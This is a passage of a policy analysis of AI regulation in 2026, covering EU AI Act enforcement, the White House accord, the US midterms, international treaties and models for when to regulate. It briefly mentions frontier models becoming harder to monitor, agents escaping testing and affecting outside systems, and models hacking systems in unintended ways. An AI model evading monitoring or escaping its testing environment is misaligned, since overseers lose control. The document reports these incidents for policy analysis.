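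In November, the Commission asked how many incidents had happened, which of them affected Europe, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and security. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Virkkunen said both companies had reported their incidents, as the AI Act requires, but the reports did not give her an overall picture.

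The Act excludes models under research and development, which some lawyers think puts testing beyond the Commission's reach. A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they start to apply if a model gets out and affects the EU market. The official believed this had happened with Hugging Face. Unnamed sources gave Bloomberg another argument, that the incidents could amount to a failure to assess risks during internal research.

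The official's argument would make a developer's liability depend on where its escaped agents go, which the developer may not be able to predict. Under the other argument, a developer could break the law through careless testing even if its agents never touched a European system. Mondaq points out that each request for information must state its legal basis and purpose, so the two companies may already have some idea which argument the Commission prefers. If a court accepted either argument, the July attack would have helped to extend the AI Act to internal testing without any amendment. But the attack happened before 2 August, and it is unclear whether the Commission can fine a company for conduct that predates its power to impose fines.

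In November, three advocacy organizations wrote to the EU's national leaders, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. They called for full use of the Commission's powers, up to removing a model from the market. They also wanted the EU to be able to verify what companies say about their computation and test results, because the strictest duties now depend on the companies' own declarations. By early December, the Commission had adopted no new rule in response to the incidents.

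### The White House accord

In Washington, the incidents contributed to a voluntary agreement. On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which describes four layers of control. Companies monitor their models during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed.

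One clause plainly reflects the summer's events. Under it, companies are to ensure that their models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* links this wording to disclosures from three signatories: four cases at Anthropic, and testing incidents at OpenAI and Meta. Outside audits were an older idea, included in the federal draft of June 2026 and in California's SB 1047 two years earlier. Kingdon would expect this, since specialists had the proposal ready before the incidents made it attractive.

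The accord is a non-binding statement of intent. It has no penalties and does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) observes. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, adds that it prescribes no common method of testing. Two companies could therefore each pass an audit that the other would fail. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", while House Speaker Mike Johnson described it as a statement of principles and voluntary commitments.

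It is unclear whether the accord makes a federal law more likely. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes the text as saying that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. A company that has publicly accepted outside audits will find it awkward to tell Congress that such audits are unworkable. But the accord also lets opponents of a law say that the industry has already dealt with the problem, and the president told reporters at the signing that AI firms should police themselves.

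The accord also fits two of the other explanations. Several of the companies could largely carry out the agreed measures with existing staff and procedures, which fits the industry explanation. At the same event, President Trump described the technology as a contest with one winner and "probably" no second place. The incidents can explain why he wanted a safety agreement that September, but his view of the race and his opposition to regulation better explain why it was voluntary.

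### The November midterms

Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, along with their 56 seats in the Senate. In an NBC exit poll described by Lau and colleagues, more than half of voters said that AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. The opinion surveys left open whether Americans who want AI rules care enough to let the subject affect their votes, and the exit poll partly answers that question.

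The poll combined AI with data centers, so it does not show that these voters voted for frontier regulation. Data centers cause local disputes over electricity prices, water and land, and a voter angry about a power bill would have given the same answer as one afraid of uncontrollable AI. The president's party also usually loses House seats in midterm elections, so Democrats would probably have gained some seats even if AI had not been an issue.

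So far the election has mostly produced promises and proposals. Senator Ed Markey joked about how many subpoenas Democrats would issue, and Democrats have said they will examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents. Representative Trahan rewrote the FRONTIER Act after the election so that stricter state laws would survive. The rewrite also widens incident reporting, possibly in response to the summer's problems. The change on state law is easier to attribute to the election, because Trahan no longer needed to satisfy a Republican majority in the next House.

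Democrats and Republicans in the House also founded an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has more than two dozen members. Its chairs are Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and Republican Nathaniel Moran of Texas. When an AI system malfunctions or someone compromises it, the caucus is supposed to find out why and advise Congress. A caucus cannot pass a bill or issue a subpoena, but it could have proposals ready for Congress when the next incident occurs, and Birkland's work suggests that such preparation is important.

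The election result also changed what Brussels thought was worth attempting. According to Uuk's summary, the Financial Times reported that the EU was renewing its push for global AI rules in the hope that a weakened President Trump would be easier to persuade. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen saw an opening to raise the subject with members of Congress but did not expect quick results.

### Testing the explanation

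Listing the responses by their legal status shows how little binding law the incidents and the election had produced by early December 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Response | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 31 July | Commission officials say they are in contact with OpenAI and Anthropic | Statement |
| 29 September | White House accord | Voluntary commitment |
| 9 October | Special meeting of the EU's scientific panel | Advice |
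| October and November | Commission questions OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents | Use of an existing law |
| November | New House caucus on AI | Forum without legal powers |
| 19 November | Trahan's revised version of the FRONTIER Act | Proposal |
| Early December | Commission reportedly plans formal proceedings | Unconfirmed plan |

Illinois had a law requiring annual audits of frontier developers in force or on the books by September, but legislators had probably settled its text before the attack, since the state's legislature normally ends its spring session on 31 May. The sponsors of the original FRONTIER Act had also published the draft behind it weeks before the attack. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers* mentions that US lawmakers proposed a "kill switch" after the attack, which would let developers shut down dangerous models. California's legislature had passed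 a shutdown requirement in SB 1047 two years earlier.

In the United States, incidents largely explain when the government acted, and institutions largely explain how. The president could not impose audits without a statute and did not want one, so he obtained signatures. Congress had no AI statute under which to question companies, so its members worked on bills. In Brussels, however, legislators had fixed the starting date for enforcement long before, and the incidents mainly influenced which companies the Commission would question first and about what. Had the same attack happened in July 2025, the Commission would not have had even that power.

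Incidents also do not always lead to more regulation. Anthropic's demonstration of Mythos in the spring led the White House to consider compulsory clearance for new models, but the White House dropped the idea within weeks. A theory of policy windows can describe this afterward, but an observer in early May could not have used it to predict that the window would close.

The evidence that elections cause change is stronger than the evidence for incidents, at least where one person can act alone. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, though no incident or change in public opinion had prompted it. Elections work more slowly in the EU, where no single office controls policy. Europeans elected a new Parliament in June 2024, and a new Commission that put more weight on competitiveness took office that December. The Commission did not propose delaying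 the high-risk rules until November 2025, and it then needed Parliament and the member states to agree.

Party control alone does not explain US policy on AI, because the dispute over state AI laws is partly among Republicans. The president and congressional leaders want light national rules, while other Republican legislators want to protect their states' powers or their constituents. In 2025, when Republicans controlled the White House and Congress, the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI laws. A Republican wrote Utah's frontier bill, another co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, and a third now helps lead the House caucus. Denford and colleagues note that senators and governors within both parties disagree about the states' role.

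The states will soon provide a better test. Democrats gained six governorships in November, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments. Those states will have nearly the same incomes, populations and laws in 2027 as in 2026, and their legislators will hear about the same AI incidents as legislators elsewhere. If party control matters as much as Parinandi and colleagues tentatively found, those states should pass noticeably more AI laws over the next two years than comparable states where party control did not change.

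## Why international bodies produce principles and reports before binding rules

No party or country has full control of an international body, whereas a party with full control of a state government can pass an AI law within months. Most of what international bodies adopt takes effect only if governments carry it out at home. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) cites an OECD count of more than 1,300 national and international AI policies, the vast majority without enforceable obligations. It identifies three obstacles to global regulation: the speed of the technology, rivalry between governments, and the weak position of poorer countries and civil society in the talks. The speed of the technology cannot be the main obstacle, because the EU and California legislated despite it.

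### What each body can do

Some of these bodies could have chosen a stronger instrument. The OECD, whose 38 members are mostly rich economies, can adopt binding decisions or non-binding recommendations, both of which need its members' agreement. It adopted a recommendation on AI in 2019 and has since revised it. UNESCO's members can adopt a treaty by a two-thirds majority or a recommendation by a simple majority. They also chose a recommendation for AI, which they adopted in November 2021.

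*What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) describes UNESCO's text as the only international AI document agreed among all recognized countries. This is slightly overstated, because the United States left UNESCO in 2018 and did not rejoin until 2023. It is due to leave again at the end of December 2026.

The G7 has no charter or permanent staff, and the country holding its rotating presidency sets the agenda. Through the Hiroshima Process, which Japan started in 2023, G7 members agreed on guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. The OECD now collects companies' reports on how they apply the code.

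The UN General Assembly can recommend but cannot legislate. In August 2025 it created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both limited to civilian AI. The Dialogue is scheduled to meet in Geneva in July 2026 and in New York in 2027. The panel's annual report has to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel can describe the evidence on a risk but cannot tell governments what to do about it.

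Only the Security Council can impose duties on every UN member, and any of its five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto them. In September 2026 the Council discussed AI at a briefing with major AI companies and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, but briefings don't create obligations.

The AI summits have no founding treaty. The host chooses the theme and the guests, and each government decides whether to sign the final declaration. The network of national AI institutes is a technical group where government offices, including CAISI in the United States, compare methods for testing models. The members dropped "safety" from the network's name in December 2025.

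| Body | Mandate | Members | How it decides | Main AI instrument | Date | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Economic policy | 38 countries | Agreement of all members | AI Principles | 2019 | Political commitment |
| UNESCO | Education, science and culture | 194 countries | Majority for a recommendation | Recommendation on the Ethics of AI | November 2021 | Voluntary |
| G7 | Coordination among large rich economies | 7 countries and the EU | Consensus | Hiroshima principles and code of conduct | October 2023 | Voluntary |
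| AI summits | Chosen by the host | Invited governments | Each government decides whether to sign | Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | Political statement |
| Council of Europe | Human rights, democracy and the rule of law | 46 countries | Two-thirds majority to adopt a treaty | Framework Convention on AI | Open since September 2024 | Binds those that ratify it, once in force |
| Network of AI institutes | Testing methods | 9 countries and the EU | Consensus | Joint testing exercises | November 2024 | None |
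| UN General Assembly | All UN subjects | 193 countries | Majority vote | Scientific panel and Global Dialogue | August 2025 | Advisory |

The table suggests a trade-off between outvoting governments and binding them. A majority in the General Assembly can outvote a reluctant government, but the result does not bind that government. A treaty binds only the governments that agree to it. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the scientific panel by 117 votes to 2, and it could do so over United States opposition because the panel has no power over anyone. The EU is the exception because its members agreed in advance, through the EU treaties, that a majority could bind them all.

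### How mandates shape priorities

Golpayegani and colleagues studied what these bodies emphasize, using 13 documents published between January 2018 and August 2025. Eight came from the EU and one each from the OECD, the G20, UNESCO, the UN and the Council of Europe. A legal researcher read six of the documents and marked every concept that seemed important, 75 in all. The team then ran all 13 documents through BERTopic, a program that groups sentences with similar meanings and lists each group's typical words, and two members agreed on a label for each group. Together, the two methods yielded 157 different concepts.

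The table gives some of the main concepts that the legal researcher found in five of the documents.

| Document | Concepts marked | Among the most important |
|---|---|---|
| OECD recommendation | 39 | Privacy, employment, human rights, risk |
| G20 ministerial statement | 45 | Sustainable development, innovation, the economy |
| UNESCO recommendation | 49 | Human rights, environmental protection, gender equality |
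| Council of Europe convention | 30 | Human rights, democracy, the rule of law |
| EU AI Act | 59 | Risk, fundamental rights, health and safety |

The Council of Europe's convention clearly reflects its mandate, while the G20's statement is mostly about growth and development. The OECD's text follows its economic mandate less closely, giving privacy and human rights as much prominence as jobs. In the computer analysis, the OECD, G20 and UN documents shared many topics, while UNESCO and the Council of Europe paid more attention to vulnerable groups, as the EU does. Computing infrastructure and sustainable development were common topics outside the EU, which fits the UN's concern with countries that have little AI of their own. The later EU documents moved from ethical principles to compliance and enforcement.

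The study has only one document from each body outside the EU, so it cannot separate the effect of a body's mandate from that of the year or the membership. Its text lists a UN report as the sixth of the six documents the legal researcher read, but its results table has the Council of Europe convention instead. The sample also excludes the G7, the summits and the International AI Safety Report, so the study could not have found a body that puts frontier risk first.

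The British government called the first summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the AI Safety Summit, and the summit's declaration singled out the most capable models. The governments there also commissioned the International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio. Its first full edition appeared in January 2025. It covers what general-purpose models can do, what could go wrong and which precautions exist, but it makes no policy recommendations. Governments that disagree about regulation can more easily agree on such a report.

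### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organization, separate from the EU and founded in 1949, whose treaties are open to countries outside Europe. In 2001 it produced the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which the United States later joined. It also set out to write the first binding international treaty on AI.

All 46 Council of Europe members took part in the talks, along with the EU and 11 other states, including the United States, Canada, Japan, Mexico and Israel, according to Data Phoenix's *Council of Europe opened a first-ever international legally binding AI safety treaty*. China did not take part. Sixty-eight representatives of civil society, universities, companies and other organizations also participated, but the governments excluded them from the group that drafted the text.

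The organizers chose a modest form of treaty from the start, a framework convention. It sets out broad principles and leaves each country to decide how to apply them, while an ordinary convention can give people specific rights. According to Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a feasibility study in December 2020 gave three reasons for preferring a framework: detailed duties might be premature, more states would be willing to join, and rigid rules might obstruct innovation.

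The European Commission and the United States dominated the negotiations, according to Hoxtell, who interviewed people involved. Commission officials deliberately slowed the talks in 2022 because the EU had not yet settled its own AI Act, and serious negotiation began only in spring 2023. American officials wanted a treaty that democracies could agree on and that would help the United States compete with China. But Congress had passed no AI law, so they could accept only duties that the government already had the power to carry out.

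#### How companies came to be treated differently

The first draft, of June 2022, applied to AI systems "regardless of whether these activities are undertaken by public or private actors". It also gave individuals rights, such as human review of a decision. Stoyanova shows that both provisions had disappeared by the draft of July 2023. The preparatory papers are secret, and the drafts alone do not show who asked for the changes.

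The dispute over companies continued for months. The United States would accept binding duties only for public bodies and companies working on their behalf. It wanted other companies left out unless a government opted to include them, while the EU wanted them included unless a government opted to exempt them. The talks stalled in January 2024, and Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024) reports that the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom threatened not to sign a treaty that applied to private companies.

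Article 3 contains the compromise. According to the text published by the Council of the European Union, each party must apply the convention to its public authorities and to private companies acting on their behalf. For other private companies, it must "address risks and impacts" in a way that conforms with the treaty's purpose, and declare whether it will do so by applying the convention's principles or by taking other appropriate measures. The convention therefore applies directly when a tax office uses AI to choose whom to audit, but when a bank uses similar software to choose who gets a loan, the protection depends on the country's declaration.

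Hoxtell describes this as a victory for the opt-in, with countries free to choose whether to apply the treaty to companies. Stoyanova's reading, which is closer to the text, is that every country has a binding duty to address the risks from companies and can choose only how to do so. In practice the two readings may not differ much, because the official explanatory report allows voluntary measures to count toward that duty. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe welcomed the draft but regretted that it "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors".

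The declarations made so far show how much the choice matters. The Dutch government Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* reproduces three, in which Norway says it will apply the convention's principles to private companies, the EU says it will do so through the AI Act, and Ukraine promises only "other appropriate measures".

Lobbying during the talks is a poor explanation for the result. Meta, Microsoft and IBM took part, but companies said little, and their attendance fell sharply after the July 2023 draft because they could see that the treaty would create no direct duties for them. American companies expected no new rules, and European ones would have to follow the AI Act anyway. The companies may have had more influence earlier, in Washington, where Congress had declined to pass legislation that the negotiators could build on.

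The Commission could also give way without losing much, because a weak treaty would leave the AI Act intact. Many EU governments cared more about attracting signatures than about strict wording.

#### National security and research

The two sides switched positions on national security. American officials wanted the treaty to cover security uses of AI, partly so that countries such as China could not join while exempting their surveillance. EU governments refused, because they had just insisted on excluding national security from the AI Act, and the Commission had no mandate to negotiate on it. The final text excludes national security.

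Governments also resisted detailed rules for research and development because they thought such rules would hold back innovation. Civil society groups did win a duty to assess how AI systems affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The treaty has no chapter on frontier models, so it would change little for the developers that most concern the AI Office, even if their home countries joined.

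#### One ratification

The convention opened for signature on 5 September 2024. By 23 October 2026, the EU and 20 states had signed it, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, according to the Dutch government's Treaty Database. Signing expresses support, but the treaty's duties do not bind a country unless it ratifies. Only the EU has ratified, on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The convention was therefore not in force in late October, although some websites describe it as if it were.

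The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU counts toward the five but not the three, since it is not a member state. It also joined on behalf of its 27 members, none of which has signed separately, so the governments most committed to the treaty cannot supply the missing ratifications. These will have to come from countries such as Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. Fifteen of the 19 members outside the EU have signed, so there are enough candidates.

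It is not unusual that the AI convention has not entered into force after two years. The Budapest Convention, which needed the same number of ratifications, took 31 months. To match that, the AI convention would need four more ratifications by about the end of 2026. Until it takes effect, the Council of Europe cannot invite countries that did not take part in the negotiations to join (European Commission, 2025), which rules out China and India for now.

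### Consensus and the most reluctant government

The most common explanation for weak international rules is that a text everyone must accept can be only as strict as its most reluctant participant allows. The Council of Europe convention fits this explanation if we consider each subject separately. The United States was the most reluctant to have it cover companies, the EU was the most reluctant to have it cover national security, and each got what it wanted on that subject.

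The United States had influence over the treaty because it could refuse to join. As an observer it had no vote, so it could not stop the members from adopting a stricter treaty without it. Suppose that one country is home to 80% of frontier development, and that we score a treaty by multiplying its strictness by the share of development it covers. A treaty with a strictness of 8 out of 10 that this country refuses to join covers the other 20% and scores 1.6. A treaty with a strictness of 3 that everyone joins scores 3. On these numbers, even a government that wants strict rules should prefer the weaker treaty.

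The calculation holds only if joining makes a difference. If the country with 80% signs but never ratifies, or meets its duty toward companies with voluntary measures it already had, the weak treaty covers much less than it appears to, and the strict one would have been the better choice. The negotiators made concessions to secure American participation in 2024, but the United States has so far signed the treaty without ratifying it.

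After the Bletchley summit, governments met in Seoul in May 2024 for the AI Seoul Summit, in Paris in February 2025 for the AI Action Summit and in New Delhi in February 2026 for the AI Impact Summit. Safety was one of several themes by the second summit and a minor one by the third. In Paris, the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI that about 60 countries, including China, had accepted. In New Delhi, more than 80 countries endorsed a declaration that relied on voluntary initiatives, and the United States signed as well.

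This explanation predicts that a vaguer text will attract more signatures. But the summits never produced binding rules, so the texts did not lose legal force between Bletchley and New Delhi. Their subject changed, partly because more countries took part. A country with no frontier developer and unreliable electricity has good reason to discuss access to AI before loss of control over it. Britain's refusal to sign the Paris declaration also fits the explanation poorly, because the government said the declaration did too little on global governance and national security.

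### Choosing the forum

Another explanation is that powerful governments take each issue to the international body where they expect the best outcome, and ignore or weaken the others. The American record fits this explanation quite well. The Biden administration joined the Council of Europe talks partly to ensure that the first AI treaty suited American interests. The Trump administration prefers direct dialogue with China and voluntary agreements with companies. President Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*).

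China, by contrast, supports a central role for the UN, where developing countries are a majority. In July 2025 it also proposed a new world organization for AI cooperation, to be based in Shanghai. Companies can choose among forums too. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) argues that more consistent rules would make it harder for multinational firms to shop for the most convenient regulator. The report received funding from Google's charitable arm, which makes its warning about firms more credible, although large firms also benefit from consistent rules.

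A favorable forum can help a government set the agenda, but it cannot make another country join. In the Council of Europe's treaty negotiations, the EU gave way on companies to a country without a vote, even though EU members hold 27 of the Council's 46 seats (59%) and the treaty dealt with rights, the subject on which the EU is most confident.

The EU's latest campaign faces the same limit. Since the US midterms, the EU has renewed its push through the G7, the G20 and the UN at once, according to the *Financial Times* report that Uuk summarizes. Virkkunen argued that incidents such as the Hugging Face attack are often international and likely to happen again. Using three forums suggests that the EU does not expect any one of them to be enough.

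The United States also holds the G20 presidency in 2026 and is next in line for the G7 presidency in 2027, so an administration that opposes global rules can keep them off the agenda in both groups for much of the time.

The midterms also did not change who negotiates for the United States. The president conducts foreign policy, and a formal treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate, or 67 votes. Democrats would therefore need 11 Republicans and a president willing to submit the treaty. Congress could still help the EU by passing a domestic law with duties similar to those in Europe. The two sides could then recognize each other's audits or incident reports without a treaty.

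### Soft rules as a first stage

A more hopeful explanation is that principles and reports come first because governments need common terms and evidence before they can agree on duties. The OECD, for example, revised its definition of an AI system in November 2023. The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe convention both use nearly the same wording, which left their negotiators with one less issue to settle.

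The Seoul summit is a less certain example. Sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks from their models. In 2025 California made such frameworks compulsory for large developers, and the EU's Code of Practice included a similar commitment. The promise may have made the laws easier to pass, because companies could hardly call a duty impossible after accepting it voluntarily. But the idea predates the summit. Anthropic published a framework in 2023, and the first version of SB 1047, from February 2024, already required a safety protocol.

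In both examples, soft international rules became binding only within the EU or a US state. Most texts at the international level remain non-binding, including the OECD's recommendation after seven years and a revision. The theory sets no time limit for moving from soft to binding rules, so a defender can always answer that the binding rules are yet to come. Soft rules can also delay binding ones if governments point to them as proof that they have acted.

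### Canada's proposed Technology Stability Board

In mid-September 2026, Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney called for a global "technology stability" body. A week earlier, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic had accused both companies of gambling with people's lives (CityNews, *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world*, 2026). Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed the proposal with his G7 counterparts on 22 September, after convening a meeting of G20 ministers on safety the previous Friday. He said the body would evaluate models before companies release them, to check that they work as intended, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*.

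Carney's model is the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 created in 2009 after the financial crisis and which he chaired from 2011 to 2018. It watches for risks to the world's financial system and recommends how to reduce them. Its charter creates no legal obligations, but its recommendations matter because its members include central banks and finance ministries, which have legal power over banks at home and review one another's progress.

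AI has fewer regulators of that kind. If a technology stability board found a model dangerous, the EU's AI Office could act on the finding under the AI Act, but CAISI in the United States has no comparable power. The board would have the least effect in the country where most frontier developers are based, unless Congress first passed something like the FRONTIER Act. Common standards could still help governments that have such powers. The AI Office, for example, would no longer have to design every test itself.

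On the day Solomon met his G7 colleagues, Canada and 19 other countries, including Germany, Norway, South Africa and Turkey, issued a joint statement at the UN. The statement called on UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when models cross certain capability thresholds. Verification would go beyond anything in the Hiroshima code or the summit declarations, because someone other than the developer would check the developer's claims. But the signatories make up about a tenth of the UN's membership, and they committed only to exploring the idea. When asked whether Canada was leading the effort, Solomon pointed to domestic legislation and Canada's $150 million investment in Bengio's work on safer AI.

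The proposal has since gained supporters, but it still has no structure. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said Europe would work with Canada and others on model evaluation, early warnings and AI security. The advocacy groups that wrote to EU leaders in November asked them to back the board. Carney met President Xi that month and raised AI again at a summit of Pacific countries in Shenzhen, but the Canadian account of the Xi meeting included no mechanism or timetable, according to EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026).

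Canada and its partners could set up a board among willing countries without American permission, agree on tests, and hope that developers cooperate so they can sell in those markets. The most reluctant government could not hold back such a board, but it would not be a member either. Waiting for Washington would probably produce another set of voluntary principles. On 3 December Solomon told reporters that "we need to set something up very quickly", but he did not directly say whether the board would go ahead, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026).

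## Whether to regulate early and broadly or later and narrowly

Governments that agree about the danger of frontier AI can still disagree about when to act. Some, like Canada's, want to act quickly, while others prefer to wait for more evidence. Some of the difference between jurisdictions may therefore come from disagreement about timing rather than from values or lobbying.

### Collingridge's dilemma

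David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, when a government could still easily change its course, nobody knows enough about the harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). For example, governments began to limit pollution from cars only after millions were on the road and whole cities depended on driving.

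People who worry most about regulating a technology before its effects are known want to wait, while those who worry most that it will become too entrenched to control want to act early. Collingridge recommended choices that are easy to correct. He advised societies to keep several technical options open and to prefer systems made of many small units over a few large ones with specialized, expensive equipment. Frontier AI fits this advice poorly because it depends on a handful of developers and enormous data centers.

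The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that Collingridge's dilemma is real but less disabling than it sounds. Regulators have often succeeded when a new technology did harm in a familiar way, for example by emitting a known pollutant. They also did well with nuclear power, because a small number of competent operators could build in several layers of protection. Collingridge had considered nuclear power the clearest case of his dilemma. The article puts technologies with "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined" capabilities among the hardest to manage.

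General-purpose models fit that last description, but like nuclear power, they have few operators. Regulators probably have a better chance of controlling how a few companies train and secure frontier models than of predicting what millions of people will do with them.

### The best case for each side

The best-known call for early action is the open letter of March 2023, which asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The signatories wanted time to develop safety protocols that would make such systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The case for acting early rests on politics as well as risk. The benefits of a new technology usually come quickly and go to identifiable companies and customers, while the harms come later and fall on everyone. Each year of delay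 gives more people a stake in leaving the technology unregulated, so a government that waits for proof of harm may no longer be able to act on it.

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, argues for patience. In a 2024 op-ed republished by Business & Finance, he wrote that a pause would delay the benefits of AI, and that governments should make sure their fears "are based on more than speculation". He prefers small experiments. He also points to research on medical implants, where patenting fell by 35% after a court case raised the prospect of wider liability for suppliers. On this view, even the possibility of regulation deprives people of products that would otherwise have been invented.

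Gans concedes that his opponents have some good historical examples. Leaded gasoline and the refrigerant Freon were both useful inventions that did serious damage before governments banned them.

Early rules tend to be broad because legislators who do not yet know where harm will come from can guard against it by covering many uses. Legislators who wait can write a rule for the harm that has appeared. But a government can also regulate early and narrowly.

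### A worked example

In an illustrative example, a rule causes a loss of 3 in each of two periods. The technology has a 0.1 probability of being dangerous, in which case it causes a loss of 20 in each period without the rule. After the first period, everyone learns whether the technology is dangerous, and the government can adopt or repeal the rule.

If the government waits, the expected harm in the first period is 0.1 × 20 = 2. It then adopts the rule only if the technology has turned out to be dangerous, which adds an expected burden of 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. If it acts at once, the rule imposes a burden of 3 in the first period, and the government keeps it only if the technology turns out to be dangerous, which again adds 0.3. The total expected loss is 2.3 if the government waits and 3.3 if it acts at once, so waiting is better.

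Suppose instead that harm done in the first period continues in the second whatever the government does. For example, a criminal group that has copied a model's weights will still have them after a security rule takes effect. Waiting then risks a harm of 40 instead of 20, which raises its expected cost to 4. Acting early is now better because its expected cost is still 3.3. But if the government can never repeal an early rule, acting early costs 3 in each period, or 6 in total, and waiting is better again.

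| Assumption | Cost of waiting | Cost of acting now | Acting is cheaper if the chance of danger is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm stops when the rule starts | 2.3 | 3.3 | 15% |
| First-period harm continues regardless | 4 | 3.3 | About 8% |
| The same, and nobody can repeal the rule | 4 | 6 | 15% |

Two governments that both put the chance of harm at 10% could therefore reach opposite decisions, because one worries about permanent harm and the other about rules that are never repealed. If the harm would be lasting, acting early has the smaller expected loss as long as the chance of repealing an unnecessary rule is above about 74%.

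A rule's breadth affects the choice between acting early and waiting because it changes the rule's cost. If a narrow rule gave the same protection for 1 per period instead of 3, acting would cost 1.1 and waiting 2.1, even if harm stopped as soon as the rule took effect. This lower cost is the best argument for early disclosure laws such as California's. The argument fails if the danger comes from something the narrow rule does not cover, which was Governor Newsom's stated objection to SB 1047.

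The row that fits frontier AI depends on the harm. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 for everyone because the model ran on servers it controlled, but nobody can recall a model once its weights have been stolen or published. The case for acting early is therefore much stronger for preventing the theft of weights and for decisions about open release than for most uses of a hosted chatbot.

### Acemoglu and Lensman's model

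The MIT economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) turned this reasoning into a full model in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. In their model, each of the economy's many sectors can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may carry a hidden danger. If it does, a disaster happens at a random date, and some sectors that have switched cannot switch back. The damage in each sector is proportional to how capable the technology has become.

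People in the model learn only by waiting. Every year without a disaster makes it a little less likely that one is coming, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman then work out what a planner who counts everybody's gains and losses would do. The planner switches a sector when

gain from switching this year > (probability that the technology is dangerous × yearly chance of disaster if it is × chance of being unable to switch back) × loss from being stuck.

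In their numerical example, the technology initially has a 20% probability of being dangerous. If it is, the chance of disaster is 5% a year, and half the sectors using it would be unable to stop. Multiplying the three gives a risk of 0.5% a year for each sector that switches. Because the loss would be permanent, the new technology would have to be 25% more productive on the first day to justify the switch even in the sector with the least to lose. In the most dangerous sector, no productivity advantage would be enough at that point, because the damage grows along with productivity.

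The planner therefore adopts the new technology slowly at first and faster later. The probability of danger falls from 20% to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster, and to about 3% after 40 years. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, against 2% for the old one, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8% a year.

Faster improvement in a technology can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. It makes a disaster worse, and it also makes the distant future so valuable that a few years' delay matters little by comparison. This holds only when the damage in a sector would exceed what the technology produces there. If the damage would be smaller, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

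In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, private companies adopt the new technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. A separate tax for each sector would correct this, but a regulator would need to know a great deal to set it. A single tax can slow adoption across all sectors but cannot stop a profitable, dangerous sector from adopting first. Acemoglu and Lensman instead suggest keeping the technology out of the most harmful sectors until the risk has fallen, and they regard this as support for the AI Act's regulation of high-risk uses.

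The model addresses how quickly an economy should adopt a technology, not when a legislature should pass a law. It supports early legislation only indirectly, since a restriction has to exist before companies switch. The delays are long partly because the example makes the two technologies equally productive in the first year, so switching brings no gain at first. Acemoglu and Lensman say that their conclusions depend on their assumptions, and that the true values are hugely uncertain.

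### Learning by waiting or by using

The most important assumption is that time alone reveals the danger. *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (Gans, 2025) changes this assumption. In its two-period model, a regulator discovers harm only if people use AI, and wider use makes discovery more likely. The table shows how the chance to learn changes the best amount of use in the first period. Here, an optimist expects the benefits to exceed the harms on present evidence.

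| How people learn | If they can reverse adoption | If they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| By using AI | Use more | Optimists use less, pessimists may use more |
| In a laboratory, over time | No change | Optimists use less, pessimists do not change |

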